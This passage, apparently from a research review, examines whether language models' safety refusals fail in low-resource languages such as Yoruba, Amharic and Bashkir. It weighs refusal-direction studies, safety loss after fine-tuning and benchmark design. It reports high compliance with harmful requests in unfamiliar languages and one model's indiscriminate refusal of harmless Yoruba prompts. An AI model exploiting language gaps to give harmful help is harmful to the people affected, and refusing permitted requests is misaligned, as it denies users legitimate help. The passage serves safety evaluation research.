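This supports the idea that safety training can fail in a language the model partly understands. But the title claims more than the experiment can show. The harmful requests come from collections such as AdvBench and the harmless ones from a general set of instructions, so the two sets differ in both topic and intent. A model that recognises a few words for weapons or drugs could tell them apart without understanding what the user wants. Recognising that a request is about poison also takes less understanding than answering it.

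The remaining failures have more than one cause. With the classifier in place, Gemma still didn't refuse some harmful requests, and the classifier had wrongly labelled 94 per cent of these harmless. For Qwen, the classifier had correctly labelled 68 per cent of the unrefused requests harmful, but Qwen didn't refuse them even with the direction added.

The untreated models' results also show why refusals of harmful requests mean little without a harmless comparison:

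| Model and language | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, Swahili | 86.2% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Swahili | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Swahili | 22.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Amharic | 4.4% | 5.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Yoruba | 43.5% | 39.8% |

Qwen refused more harmful requests in Yoruba than in any of the other five low-resource languages, but it refused nearly as many harmless ones. If researchers compared surprisal only with refusals of harmful requests, they would count Yoruba as the safest of the six.

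### Evidence that the signal itself is weak

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about what carries over from English. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), they compared the direction from safe to harmful prompts in English with the corresponding direction in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They calculated how much of the English direction was left in the other language:

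retained share = (English direction · other direction) ÷ (English direction · English direction)

The dot means multiplying two lists of numbers item by item and adding the results. A share of 100 per cent means that harmful prompts differ from safe ones along the English direction as much as they do in English. The share was below 10 per cent in every language for Mistral, Llama and Qwen 2.5, except for Swahili on Llama, where it was about 27 per cent.

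A small retained share can be compatible with the good separation that Aziz and colleagues found. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ by 10 units along the direction in English and by 1 unit in Twi, a retained share of 10 per cent. If the scores within each Twi group have a standard deviation of 0.3 units, a harmful prompt still scores higher than a harmless one 99 per cent of the time. But a refusal mechanism calibrated to the English difference would fail to respond to the smaller one in Twi.

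This doesn't fully reconcile the studies, because some of the retained shares are negative. For Amharic on Llama the figure is −7.4 per cent, so harmful prompts were on average slightly further towards the harmless side than safe ones. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful and safe prompts separated well above chance in Amharic on a Llama model of similar size. They used different prompts, took activations from a different layer, and pooled ten languages instead of using only English. Any of these differences might explain the disagreement. Oppong and colleagues scored no replies, so their figures can't show which measure corresponds better to actual refusals.

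They also found that literal translations and culturally adapted versions of the harmful prompts gave almost the same direction within each language, with a similarity of at least 0.95 out of 1. They take this as a sign that the models represent the shared meaning without connecting it to refusal. Some of the similarity comes from the method, though, because both calculations subtract the same average for safe prompts.

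Models may have a representation problem after all in the languages where they fail most often. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to the same collection of requests, checked the translations by hand and tested Qwen 2.5 14B. The silhouette score in the table measures how clearly harmful and harmless prompts are separated in the model's activations. It is close to 1 when the two groups are well separated and close to 0 when they overlap.

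| Language | Complied with harmful requests | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance to 1 per cent in Belarusian but only to 41 per cent in Bashkir and 43 per cent in Tajik. If the models detected harm equally well in all three languages and only failed to refuse, the addition should work about equally well in each. However, groups that overlap overall can still differ along one direction, so low silhouette scores don't rule out the kind of separation that Aziz and colleagues measured. The compliance rates also come from WildGuard, which may have counted some deflections as compliance.

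All the models in these three studies are open, so anyone can calculate the surprisal of the same prompts. If the harmfulness signal weakens as surprisal rises, that would give the unfamiliarity argument a mechanism. If the signal instead depends mainly on how much safety training the models received in each language, that would suggest surprisal is at best a proxy for the amount of training.

### A correlation about forgetting

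*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation between perplexity and safety, but it concerns the perplexity of responses rather than prompts. The paper studied why models lose their safety training when developers later train them on harmless data. The researchers first trained models to respond safely in several ways, from stock refusals to explanations of why a request is harmful. They then measured how improbable each newly trained model's responses were under the original model, and how much more harmful its responses became after further training on 10,000 harmless instructions.

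Models whose safe responses had a higher perplexity tended to lose more of their safety after further training. With Llama 3 8B, stock refusals led to responses with a perplexity of 38.4, and the rate of harmful responses rose from 42 to 80 per cent. Explanatory responses had a perplexity of 3.6, and the rate rose from 35 to 61 per cent. The correlation between perplexity and loss of safety was between 0.49 and 0.67 within each of the three combinations of model and training data, but only 0.28 when the researchers pooled all three.

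The correlation of 0.28 is between the perplexity of a model's replies and forgetting. It involves neither the perplexity of users' prompts nor failures on unfamiliar requests, so it is not evidence for or against the claim that unfamiliar prompts are more dangerous. It does show how much a correlation can change when researchers combine different groups.

### How pooling can create a correlation

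Combining languages can also produce a strong correlation that doesn't exist within any of them. In this invented example, each language has three prompts. The cells show the surprisal of the prompt and the share of replies that are unsafe:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Correlation within the language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80 bits, 4% | 100 bits, 7% | 120 bits, 4% | 0 |
| Language C | 180 bits, 19% | 200 bits, 22% | 220 bits, 19% | 0 |
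| Language D | 280 bits, 36% | 300 bits, 33% | 320 bits, 36% | 0 |

Across all nine prompts, the correlation is 0.97. But within a single language, surprisal doesn't indicate which prompts are riskier. The correlation comes entirely from differences between the three languages' averages, which could have many causes. For example, English may have had the most safety training, and language D may have had the least, along with the least ordinary training text.

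The same problem arises if a researcher compares only language averages. Languages with little training text tend to have higher surprisal, worse results on general tests, less safety training, worse translations and less reliable judges. Any of these could explain the correlation of −0.70 that Atil and colleagues report between general ability in a language and unsafe responses. A correlation between surprisal and unsafe responses would be just as hard to interpret, and with ten languages it would have to exceed 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

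Pooling data across languages can also hide a real relationship. If higher surprisal raised the risk of a safety failure within every language, but the developers had given the least familiar languages extra safety training, the pooled correlation could be zero or negative.

### A test that compares too many things at once

In *LSR*, a safety benchmark for West African languages, Faruna (2026) attributes failures to tokenisation and to English-heavy training that ties refusals to English tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90 per cent of harmful prompts in English, 55 per cent in Yoruba, 50 in Igbo, 40 in Hausa and 35 in Igala. These figures fit this explanation and several others equally well.

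The English prompts were direct questions, while those in the other languages wrapped the request in a story, a historical theme or a traditional role, so the difference in refusals could come from the framing rather than the language. The classifier counted a response as a refusal if it contained an English phrase such as "I cannot" or was very short, so it could miss a longer refusal in Yoruba. There were only 14 prompts in each language, and if a model refuses 5 of them, its true refusal rate could be anywhere between about 16 and 61 per cent. Faruna acknowledges the problems with the classifier and the number of prompts. The benchmark doesn't measure token counts or surprisal, so its results can't show whether tokenisation contributes to the difference.

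### What an adequate test would need

A better test would use several open models, so that researchers could calculate surprisal with the same model that answers the requests. It would start from the matched harmful and harmless prompts described earlier, with verified translations into as many languages as possible. More prompts would give a more precise estimate of the relationship within each language, but a more precise comparison between languages would require more languages. With 30 languages, a correlation of 0.36 between the language averages would be statistically significant, while with ten it would have to reach 0.63. The test should include some languages with plenty of ordinary text but little safety training, if developers are willing to identify them. Without these languages, it couldn't separate the effect of having little text from the effect of having little safety training.

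Each model should answer every prompt several times. Zhang and colleagues found that responses were less consistent in low-resource languages, where the same prompt could get a refusal on one attempt and harmful help on another. In their simulations, one underlying factor accounted for 24 per cent of the variation with a single attempt per prompt and 73 per cent with ten.

Judges then have to label each reply as harmful help, refusal or deflection. Native speakers should check a sample in every language so that the researchers can correct for differences in the judges' error rates. Refusals of the harmless prompts show that a model refuses indiscriminately, as Qwen did in Yoruba, and the quality of its other answers to those prompts shows how well it can answer in that language. If a model can't explain in Zulu how to make a dye, its failure to explain how to make a poison is little evidence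 that it is safe.

The measure of unfamiliarity for prompt i in language L could be

rᵢL = log₂( surprisal in language L ÷ surprisal of the English version )

A value of 1 means that the translation has twice the surprisal of the English prompt. The researchers would divide this into the average for the language, r̄L, and the prompt's difference from that average, dᵢL. They could then fit a formula such as

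log-odds of harmful help = aᵢ + uL + b·dᵢL + c·r̄L + e·r̄L²

The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of harmful help divided by the probability of any other reply. The term aᵢ accounts for some requests being harder to handle safely than others, and uL accounts for everything else that distinguishes a language. If b is positive, prompts with unusually high perplexity for their language get more harmful help. The terms with c and e describe differences between languages, and the squared term allows harmful help to rise and then fall. A similar formula for deflection would show whether any fall comes from a lack of understanding.

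The researchers need to do the same calculation for the harmless prompts so that they can compare the two ratios. If both are equally high, any connection with safety must come from the language as a whole.

The researchers should fit the formulas on some languages and predict the results in others, leaving out whole language families. Otherwise a formula fitted on Zulu could do well on Xhosa because the two are closely related. They should also compare surprisal with simpler predictors, including each model's overall safety, the difficulty of each prompt in other languages, the amount of text available in the language, and the model's general test results in that language. If adding surprisal to these doesn't improve the predictions, a developer deciding which languages to test first has no reason to calculate it.

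Even if perplexity predicts safety failures, that would not show that unfamiliarity causes them. To test this, researchers could train a copy of a model on more ordinary Zulu text, without any examples of refusals, and measure how its surprisal and its replies change. If unfamiliarity itself prevents refusals, the copy should refuse more harmful requests in Zulu. If the failures come from a lack of safety training in Zulu, it should refuse no more than before, and it might give more harmful help because it understands the requests better. Researchers would also need to train a second copy on the same amount of extra English text as a control, because further training on harmless data can itself weaken refusals. They could give a third copy a small number of refusals in Zulu and no other new text, to test whether a model can become safer in a language that it still predicts badly.
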